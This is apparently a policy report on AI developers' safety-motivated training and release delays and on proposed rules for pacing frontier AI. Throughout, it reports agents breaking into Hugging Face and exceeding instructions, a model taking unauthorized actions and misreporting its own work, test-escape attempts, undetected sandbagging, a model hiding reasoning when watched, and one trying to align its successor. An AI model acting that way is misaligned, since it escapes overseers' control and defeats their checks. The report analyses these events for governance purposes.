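Developers have held back models and training runs because protections were late, and these delays are the only direct evidence of how large readiness gaps have been. The table covers delays that the developer attributed to safety or security. It excludes delays caused by disappointing results or infrastructure problems, because those move the feasibility date. For example, Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 by the end of 2024, but Amodei later said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked the delay to slow progress across the industry rather than to safety.

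| Model | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | Condition for resuming | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Mass production of misleading text | Almost 9 months | Evidence from smaller releases | OpenAI |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release | Testing and safety work | About 7 months after training | – | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Release | More safety tests | About 3 weeks | Completion of the tests | Altman |
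| Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release | Hacking ability | About 4 months | Stronger cyber safeguards | Amodei |
| OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Hugging Face break-in, signs of Critical hacking ability | 2 weeks | Secure environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned run, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Too little evidence of alignment | At least 10 days | Validated safeguards, more evidence | OpenAI |
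| Astra, August 2026 | Some training and tests | Possible Critical hacking ability | Varied by task | Move to more secure environments | OpenAI |
| Claude, summer 2026 | Riskier reinforcement learning | Alignment and security | Several weeks | – | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Training and use with tools | Agents exceeded their instructions | Reportedly 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
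| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Unauthorized actions, poor reporting of its own work | Withheld | Meeting OpenAI's bar for both | OpenAI |
| Next Claude model, November 2026 | Pretraining | Theft of weights, alignment | At least 6 weeks | Satisfaction with progress by January | Amodei |
| Some new Claude models, November 2026 | General release | Weak misuse classifiers | Open | Better classifiers | Amodei |
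| One Claude model, November 2026 | Wider use by staff | Testing and monitoring | Unknown | – | Amodei |

### Finished models kept from the public

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in steps, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay mostly helped OpenAI learn how dangerous the model was, and did little to prevent misuse once anyone could download it.

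GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released in March 2023. OpenAI used those seven months for outside testing and for training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It was also preparing a product and hadn't announced an earlier release date, so seven months is an upper limit on how long safety work delayed the release.

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model days before its planned release. He wanted more safety tests and was "not yet sure" how long they would take, according to Silicon UK. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw it or add a missing protection. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, even in this fairly clear case. Aidan Clark, who led the team, said it wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis", which presumably included performance.

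Claude Mythos was held back longer than any other recent model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), citing a post by Amodei, reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made none generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. Officially, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access until then, but an unauthorized group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model in April.

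The public waited four months if one counts Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June. When Anthropic released updated versions in November, it still restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic was therefore still withholding the Mythos line from the public nine months after it had the first Mythos model.

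It is also unclear how much of the wait was due to safety. Amodei listed it among decisions that had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer, and wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the listed decisions were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. He doesn't say whether the Mythos decision was one of them. A company might limit access to a large model regardless of safety if, for example, it had too few chips to serve everyone.

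### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The disruption around OpenAI's summer pause lasted longer than the two weeks that news reports usually give. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each task before letting it resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

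On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. The hold lasted at least ten days, and probably longer, since it began before the announcement. OpenAI had learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the break-in, so some of its frontier work was probably on hold for more than five weeks.

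When OpenAI moved its paused Astra work to more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment tasks, which let them catch up while other research waited. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That is plausible for delays to development, but Anthropic had already held back the release of Mythos for much the same reason.

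Anthropic at first responded to OpenAI's pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had also built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task.

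OpenAI paused again in late September, after disclosing more cases of agents exceeding their instructions. This pause was broader than August's. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted the company as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause reportedly lasted 11 days, but this figure is less certain than the two-week figure for August, which OpenAI published itself.

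On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the new model was less lazy than its predecessors but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority. The planned retraining may therefore make it less persistent.

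Reports variously call OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, a hold and a shelving. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, calls it a delay, which implies that the model will eventually come out. But OpenAI may instead release a retrained model under another name, much as Fable 5 reached the public in place of Mythos. GPT-6.1 Astra would then have no release date from which to measure the delay.

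### What Anthropic stopped in November 2026

The three restrictions in Amodei's essay of 30 November apply to different models and have different conditions for ending.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work falls short by then, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei put the delay at "at least six weeks", but even with a January start it could be as long as 13 weeks, if the run moved from 1 November to 31 January.

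Anthropic also postponed the general release of some finished models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* gives the same reason but no date. Anthropic was still releasing some models, as Fable 5.2 had come out only three weeks earlier. Scripps News quoted Amodei as calling the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly".

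The limit on staff use may be the most informative of the three for estimating readiness, because it applied to a finished model that Anthropic did not yet trust with its own employees. But the company gave few details about the model or how long the restriction lasted.

All three restrictions were still recent in early December, and the pretraining delay had at least a month left. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 3 December, thezvi doubted that Anthropic would recognise when it could no longer build AI safely, and stop. The January decision will be a small test of this, because Anthropic will have to either extend the delay or declare its progress good enough.

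### Can outsiders check a delay?

The table relies almost entirely on developers' own statements. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Freedom Bunker quotes an X user who accused the company of missing its schedule by six weeks and then presenting the delay as moral restraint.

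Anthropic's stock-market filing provides some evidence against the harsher charge. According to Tech Trenches, the company said in its prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", to strengthen protection against theft of the weights. Any start planned for November was still ahead, so Anthropic wasn't excusing a date it had already missed. The statement described a decision already made, not one of the hypothetical risks that companies list in a prospectus, and Anthropic could have faced legal action if it was false. Even Tech Trenches concludes that the company did move something.

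The filing doesn't establish that the run could otherwise have started in November. Suppose Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November and moved the run to 1 January, six weeks later. If the chips or the training data would only have been ready on 15 December, safety work caused just two and a half weeks of the delay. Companies often know weeks ahead that they will miss a date, so Anthropic could have known in October that the chips or data would be late. There is no public evidence that it did, but an outsider can't rule it out without seeing Anthropic's hardware, data and software plans.

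The filing also described the purpose of the delay more narrowly than the essay did. Protection against theft is the only purpose Tech Trenches reports from the prospectus, and Amodei added alignment a month later. The added reason may be genuine, since a company can find more uses for a delay once it has decided on one. But having a second purpose makes it harder to tell what would count as finishing the work.

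Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with product launches and fundraising, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic launches products so often that almost any announcement would fall near one. WPXI reported that the company's stock closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but that is inconclusive too, because the company was joining major stock indexes that day and index funds had to buy its shares whatever Amodei wrote.

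OpenAI's delays raise the same problem. Its August statement gave the length of the pause but not the dates, the original schedule or the number of chips affected. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat more convincing, because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want a new model to show. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington on the day of the conference, and visible caution may have been useful there.

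Outside evaluators could best check a delay if the developer gave them its schedule and its reasons for delaying before the original date, along with access to records of what its chips are doing. METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, including when Anthropic disclosed the decision to investors, but they had come to measure the speed of research, not to audit the training schedule.

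### What the lengths can and cannot predict

Eight of the stops in the table have ended, counting the Mythos hold as over when Fable 5 came out. They lasted from about ten days to almost nine months. The training stops were generally shorter than the release holds, which makes commercial sense because a developer can still use and build on a model during a release hold, whereas a training stop can leave very expensive equipment without its main use. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of business conditions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

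None of the eight delays lasted a year, but that is weak evidence that a year-long delay is unlikely. Even if the eight were independent and future delays came from the same distribution, the chance that any one delay exceeds a year could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. They aren't independent, because four of them happened in one summer and autumn, mostly in response to the same kind of incident.

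Counting only the delays that have ended also makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all holds last one month and the other half last two years. After the first year, every completed hold would have lasted one month, although the true average is 12.5 months. Anthropic's current release hold has not ended and may end next week or in 2028, so an average of completed holds leaves it out.

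The work done during these delays also differed from what developers may need next. Developers mostly moved tasks to safer environments, improved classifiers, extended monitoring and ran more tests. None waited for a new generation of secure chips, a data centre that could resist a state's best spies, or a method for detecting a model that deliberately underperforms. The first model that needs one of these could be held back for years, and the two-week repairs of August 2026 provide little evidence of how long that delay would last.

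Capability may also grow faster than it did when these delays occurred. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If that happens, each new model will arrive before the previous one has been fully evaluated and safeguarded, and delays that were separate in 2026 could overlap.

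The most important limitation is that each developer decides when its own delay ends. OpenAI resumed training when it was satisfied with its safeguards, and Anthropic will do the same in January or later. So the table shows how long these companies were willing to wait, which equals the readiness gap only if they held to a fixed standard.

Commercial pressure limits how long developers are willing to wait. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its filing, Yeni Şafak reported, so holding every new model for a year would leave the company selling mostly products that customers had already begun to abandon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development alone, though the prospectus also discloses a delay of more than a month that the company chose by itself.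 Both can be true if the company will delay by weeks on its own but not by years. When the protections for a model are two years away, a company in that position is more likely to release it to selected customers, or to accept weaker protections, than to wait. The gap would still be two years, but the table would show a delay of a few months.

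## Rules that turn a late safeguard into a halt in development

A developer can train its next model even if the safeguards for it are two years away, unless the developer has promised not to or a government forbids it. Either kind of rule has to specify what triggers a halt, which activities stop, who decides, and what allows those activities to resume. Small differences in wording can determine whether development halts for a year, for a few weeks, or not at all.

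### Developers' own rules

Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that if its models' capabilities grew faster than its safeguards, it would stop training stronger models until the safeguards caught up. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had in effect agreed to pause for the whole readiness gap, however long it lasted and whatever its ordinary competitors did.

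Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause for late safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may reveal a gap to outsiders but don't oblige the company to stop.

Making a pause depend on a lead also limits how long the pause lasts. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and its protections are two years away. If it stops and its rival doesn't, it loses its lead after about six months. Its own policy then allows it to resume development with 18 months of safety work still to do. It may wait longer, but no rule would require it to. Amodei described Anthropic's measures of November 2026 as voluntary.

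Even a strict commitment has no effect until the developer agrees that the trigger has occurred. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read METR's November report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Her conclusion had no formal effect, because Anthropic decides when it has crossed its own thresholds.

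Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has to halt further development at the Critical capability level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which the company sets itself.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that the 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI has said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Still, a race between developers makes it more likely that a rival will release such a system, or will be close enough for Anthropic to set its own rule aside. A race also gives each developer more reason to cut corners.

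*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, proposed removing this weakness by making several developers stop together. Each developer would test its models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research whenever a model failed. It would then notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper considered four ways to hold developers to this: public pressure, a contract between them, a single auditor that they all hire, and law.

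Under this scheme, a developer that finds a danger doesn't fall behind by reporting it. But its rivals have to stop because of a test on a model they probably can't inspect, so they need to trust the tester. The contract version may also be illegal in the United States. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the companies might need government involvement or a new exemption from Congress.

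### Proposals from late 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. Under this principle, a developer that lacked confidence would have to slow down even if nobody had found a danger. To turn the principle into a rule, someone would have to decide whose confidence counts and how much is enough.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

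The first three principles mostly produce evidence. Companies would assess the risks themselves, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators inside the company would check that the protections worked as described. Amodei would let the government act on this evidence by blocking any commercial release, internal deployment or frontier training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but still expects the judgments to be disputed, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

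Much would depend on who carries the burden of proof. An inconclusive test lets the developer continue if the government must show that a model is too dangerous, but stops the developer if it must show that the model is safe. Such results are realistic. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Amodei's wording about unacceptable risk suggests that the government would carry the burden, but his fifth principle seems to put more of it on developers, since the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

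Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on capability itself in *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay behind OpenAI's announcement of 30 November. The first limit depends on reliable monitoring, and later limits would evolve from it. If one limit applied to the whole industry, a developer with unusually good monitoring would have to wait until it was raised.

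Any such limit needs a measure of capability. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that earlier in November, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed it as a basis for pacing development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining. It is fairly easy to compute, but it doesn't measure the capability a model gains in post-training.

Some proposals would redirect work when a company crosses a threshold. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what level. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computing power to other work, such as running existing models for customers and developing new applications.

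All of these designs require someone to judge capability or risk before development stops. Waiting periods require few judgments about risk, and caps on computing power for AI research require none.

| Rule | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Protections fall behind capability | Training of stronger models | Anthropic | Protections catch up |
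| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Protections are late and Anthropic has a significant lead | Development | Anthropic | Its own judgment, or loss of the lead |
| OpenAI's Critical level | A model reaches the level | Further development | OpenAI's leaders | Safeguards that meet its Critical standard |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Related research at every participant | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Agreed safety thresholds |
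| Amodei's blocking power | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching protection | A training run, internal use or release | Government | Better protection |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | Capability reaches the current limit | Progress beyond it | – | The limit moves |
| Waiting period | Training of a significantly stronger model ends | Its use in building later models | Lawmakers, with an agency able to extend it | The period runs out |
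| Compute cap | None, as it applies all the time | Capability research above the cap | Lawmakers or companies, with auditors | A change to the cap |

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns against leaving such choices until a crisis. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he expects governments to try pacing sooner or later, and thinks they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a sound one by then.

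### Blocking a model until its safety case is good enough

Amodei prefers blocking particular training runs or deployments to capping computing power, because blocking gives developers a competitive reason to make their technology safer. A developer that finds a better way to align or contain its models can train the next one sooner, whereas under a cap it would have to go as slowly as a careless rival.

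The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its best guess at the ideal system was a maximum risk threshold enforced through several independent assessors. In its example, a company catches a model trying to align the next model to itself. A general slowdown leaves that model running, while a risk threshold gives the company a reason to withdraw the model until the company can control it, and to adopt safer but less efficient designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

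A risk limit would also delay development at a more useful stage. Slowing research by a fixed proportion adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group cares more about the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and models are better at helping with safety research.

By the end of November the same group had published a case against relying for now on this method, which Westover calls safety-case-based pacing. A company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and must halt development until it has answered their concerns. Westover argues that even if a company could always tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, the method would be a poor way to set the pace, because it ignores what thieves could take before the company deployed anything. He concedes that poor security doesn't prove that companies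 should stop today, since it might be better to continue until models can help secure their systems, and pause then.

Westover also worries about what companies would do to avoid triggering a block. They might release fewer models, or avoid giving models hacking tests and other tasks in which they could misbehave. The public would then know less about frontier AI and might feel safer than it should. Rivals would also find a promise to stop later hard to believe, but a company can show it is serious by accepting the disadvantages of slowing down now.

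Without the imaginary box, the method relies on auditors, and companies will press them hard for approval. Suppose auditors wrongly accept the argument for a dangerous model half the time, and the developer can revise a rejected argument and resubmit it. If each decision is independent, the model has a 75% chance of passing within two attempts and a 94% chance within four. The developer would then continue with an official endorsement. Westover thinks this could be worse than an openly unrestricted race if people trust the endorsement. Since there is no agreed standard for a good safety case, officials could also favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. Auditors might also err the other way and stop development for too long.

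Amodei and Westover therefore disagree mainly about measurement. Blocks reward safer technology only if the people in charge can recognise it. If they can't, a company may do better by hiring persuasive writers than by improving its safeguards. OpenAI found problems with testing Astra, including the model's ability to underperform without detection, and these support Westover's view for models at that level. But they don't rule out blocks based on simpler requirements, such as a working alarm that goes off when an agent leaves its environment, or a secure cluster for the weights. Auditors can check many of these without judging the overall risk of catastrophe.

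Capability thresholds have a milder version of the same problem. A company could avoid the block by training its model to do badly on the test that triggers it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having other AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

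### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic calls its own 14-day version an experiment and exempts alignment, security and safety work from it.

The wait slows progress because researchers have to keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model requires the same amount of research and doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the first four models take eight, four, two and one months to develop, or 15 months in all. With a two-month wait before researchers may use each new model, the first still takes eight months, but the others take five, three and two, for a total of 18.

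Each wait adds only one month here, since the older model still does half as much as the new one would. But the delays add up to three months, which is longer than the waiting period itself. They also matter more as progress speeds up. The second model takes 25% longer to develop, and the fourth takes twice as long. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of waiting periods, because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development can accept the rule without giving up much, since they would expect it to slow hardly anything.

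A waiting period runs for a set time, whether or not the protections are ready. If containment for a model takes two years to build, a 90-day waiting period ends with 21 months of work left. The late safeguard could prolong the stop only if the agency had the power to extend the period, and the agency would then need the same kind of evidence as one that blocks training runs.

The definition of a new model also matters. If the period starts only after a large improvement, a company could avoid it by making frequent small updates, none of which looks "significant" alone. Lifland admits that his simulations are generous in assuming the rule has no such loophole.

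Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day rule. The article compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives his coding agents, one of which twice published code despite a prohibition in capital letters. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic has managers and access controls, but the exemption is hard to police. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, usually makes it more useful too.

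A company could also get around a rule that covers only its own internal use. It could pay an outside firm to do the research with the new model and send back the results, or its staff could use a rival's newer model. Lifland therefore distinguishes rules for internal use alone from "uniform" rules that also cover outside customers.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that developers be barred from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He thinks wide use would help developers find and correct alignment failures.

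This condition would connect two of the readiness dates in the model above. Under Patel's rule the 90 days wouldn't begin until the release, so a six-month release hold would keep the model out of capability research for at least nine months. Late misuse safeguards would then slow development as well as release. But companies would also lose much more by holding a release, which would tempt them to release a model before its classifiers were good enough.

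### Caps on computing power for AI research

A compute cap limits the share of a company's chips it may use to develop more capable AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. After reallocation, capability research gets 19% and customers 51%, and the shares for misuse classifiers and other research rise from 4% to 11% each. The company can earn revenue from most of the chips it moves out of capability research.

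To enforce the cap, the company would log every job on its chips, classify it, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety, though they admit the category is hard to define precisely. In a supplement, they argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing power, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21% for capability research.

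The AI Futures Project has suggested a way to protect safety research without judging each project. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to research and publish the results and most of the code. A company could still use this share for capability research, but it would supply all the computing power and its competitors would share the benefit. The minimum might start at 5% and rise to 25% once the system worked. Companies would probably keep their best methods out of such experiments to avoid publishing them, which could make the safety research less relevant to frontier models.

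Caps treat companies alike, so a government has little room to use them against a company it dislikes. But Amodei objects to this uniformity because a careful developer can't earn a higher cap.

A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of that total would return research computing to its level about 16 months earlier. From there, it would again triple every year. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons, assuming that better software alone can't set off runaway progress. In a model like that, a one-time cut should delay capabilities but not slow their growth permanently. To slow growth permanently, regulators would have to tighten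 the percentage repeatedly or limit total computing power.

### How much delay the rules would buy

All the available estimates come from the AI Futures Project and its associates. The figures for waiting periods and Anthropic's pretraining delay are medians from simulations, while the figure for the cap is a rough estimate.

| Policy | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
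| Waiting period of 14 days | In force throughout the period in which AI accelerates its own development | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year for the period of rapid self-improvement |

In these simulations, a waiting period delays the automation of AI research by roughly the length of the wait, and the automation of white-collar work by up to twice that long. The results don't establish that this ratio holds for longer waits. If it did, delaying white-collar automation by a year would take a waiting period of about six or seven months. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap, along with alternatives such as a ban on the use in AI research of any model made after January 2026.

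A 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay to a pretraining run because pretraining is only one input to AI progress. While the run waits, researchers can still improve algorithms, prepare better data, post-train existing models and use the run's chips for experiments. When the run starts, it will benefit from this work. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, six weeks of progress would be worth about 13% more computing power.

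The company loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 10% faster, researchers lose 10% of six weeks' work, or about four days. The 10% is an invented figure, but it gives a delay of the same order as Lifland's simulation. The postponed model could still arrive nearly six weeks late, and so could any capability that only this model would have had. Capabilities that depend on several more generations of research are hardly delayed. A 14-day waiting period delays research more because it recurs with each new model, including later ones that would speed up research far more than 10%.

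A longer halt to training creates another problem if research continues, because developers accumulate better methods that they have not yet used in training. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this unused progress a "software overhang". If methods improve threefold in a year, the first training run after a one-year halt can get three times as much out of the same chips. The resulting model may then exceed the capability level that the developer spent the year preparing safeguards for. During the halt, a foreign government could also steal the new methods and use them immediately. A rule that stops training until safeguards are ready therefore needs either some restriction on research or a limit on the size of the next step.

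All these estimates depend on the AI Futures Model's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the exact delays, because a rule that slows all capability research should delay progress more than one that postpones a single run, whatever the true rate of acceleration.

### Combining rules, and getting one into law

The mechanisms can be combined. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and a colleague compared the two unconditional ones. They judged caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would use both if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would have more effect later, as each new model became more useful for research. They thought the two were close enough in value that campaigners should push for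 whichever is clearly easier to pass. The post responded to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who prefers restrictions on internal use to moving computing power away from research.

*How to pace the US frontier* orders the options by how much preparation they need. The government could begin with a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It could then let training resume, and either set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research or ban companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. It would introduce risk thresholds last, once there were competent assessors. Even the pause, the simplest step, has loopholes, since companies could produce training data beforehand and use it afterwards.

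The group was confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time developers reach an Automated Coder, but its members disagreed about whether to start now. Some thought starting now was clearly good, while others thought it was roughly neutral. They all wanted trials immediately, partly because officials who wait for the milestone may not recognise it until developers have passed it.

A narrower rule may be easier to pass in the United States. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to prevent foreign theft of their model weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks such measures could attract large majorities in both parties. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won at least 56 Senate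 seats and 250 House seats in November, so an override would need substantial Republican support.

Such a law would link a late safeguard to a halt more directly than most of the proposals above, but its effect would depend on the security level it required. If Congress required SL3 on RAND's scale, the ranges given earlier imply that a leading developer might have to stop for a few months or a year. If it required SL5, which is closer to the level needed to stop a determined state, the law would probably halt the training of stronger models until at least mid-2029.

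## The case for pausing: what extra time would achieve

A law that halted the training of stronger models until 2029 or later would be a drastic measure. The argument for a long pause depends on four premises:

1. More capable AI systems could cause severe and irreversible harm.
2. The safeguards against that harm will be late.
3. More time would produce them.
4. No lesser measure, such as limited release, would be enough.

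People can favour a pause without being certain of these premises, but a pause makes little sense if any of them is clearly false. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks opponents often avoid the basic logic. Some admit that humanity survives certain realistic scenarios only by slowing down, but still oppose doing so. For those scenarios, he writes, their "plan is to die". They can reply that a slowdown would make other scenarios worse, which Carlsmith accepts is a real drawback.

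### Whether the harm could be irreversible

In September Amodei warned about a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The damage would be severe, but people could probably rebuild the affected systems, so this example alone doesn't establish the first premise. Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safer by studying its accidents, which works as long as society recovers from each one. The case for stopping before an accident happens rests on accidents nobody can undo, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI systems that can prevent people from shutting them down.

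Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of such fears. It sees little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. Drawing on long experience with environmental alarms, it argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than people suppose. But the first premise doesn't depend on volition, and the article accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* on his blog, is most afraid of AI-designed viruses. He thinks it may hardly matter whether a doomsday cult or a rogue agent releases them. The sceptical argument is therefore more relevant to the fourth premise, because if the danger is mostly misuse of a powerful tool, better biosecurity and access limits may be enough.

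Estimates of the probability vary widely. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, gives a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and calls his figures "very approximate vibes". The surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier have medians of 5 to 10%. Even 5% is a far greater risk than any other industry is allowed to impose on the public, so the disagreement mainly affects how long a pause would be worth having.

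### Whether the safeguards will be late

If a Superhuman AI Researcher becomes feasible at the end of 2027, the estimates above suggest that SL5 security would arrive 18 months to four years later, while SL3 might be ready in time. Some existing safeguards are also getting weaker. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning may therefore need a new method, and developing one could take much longer than improving the old one.

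The second premise fails if progress is slow. Fist and Khan of IFP identify three claims in an open letter on pacing signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who rejects the first claim and expects decades of gradual progress has little reason to think the safeguards will be late. thezvi thinks most sincere disagreements about AI policy stem from different expectations of this kind.

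### How long a pause has to last

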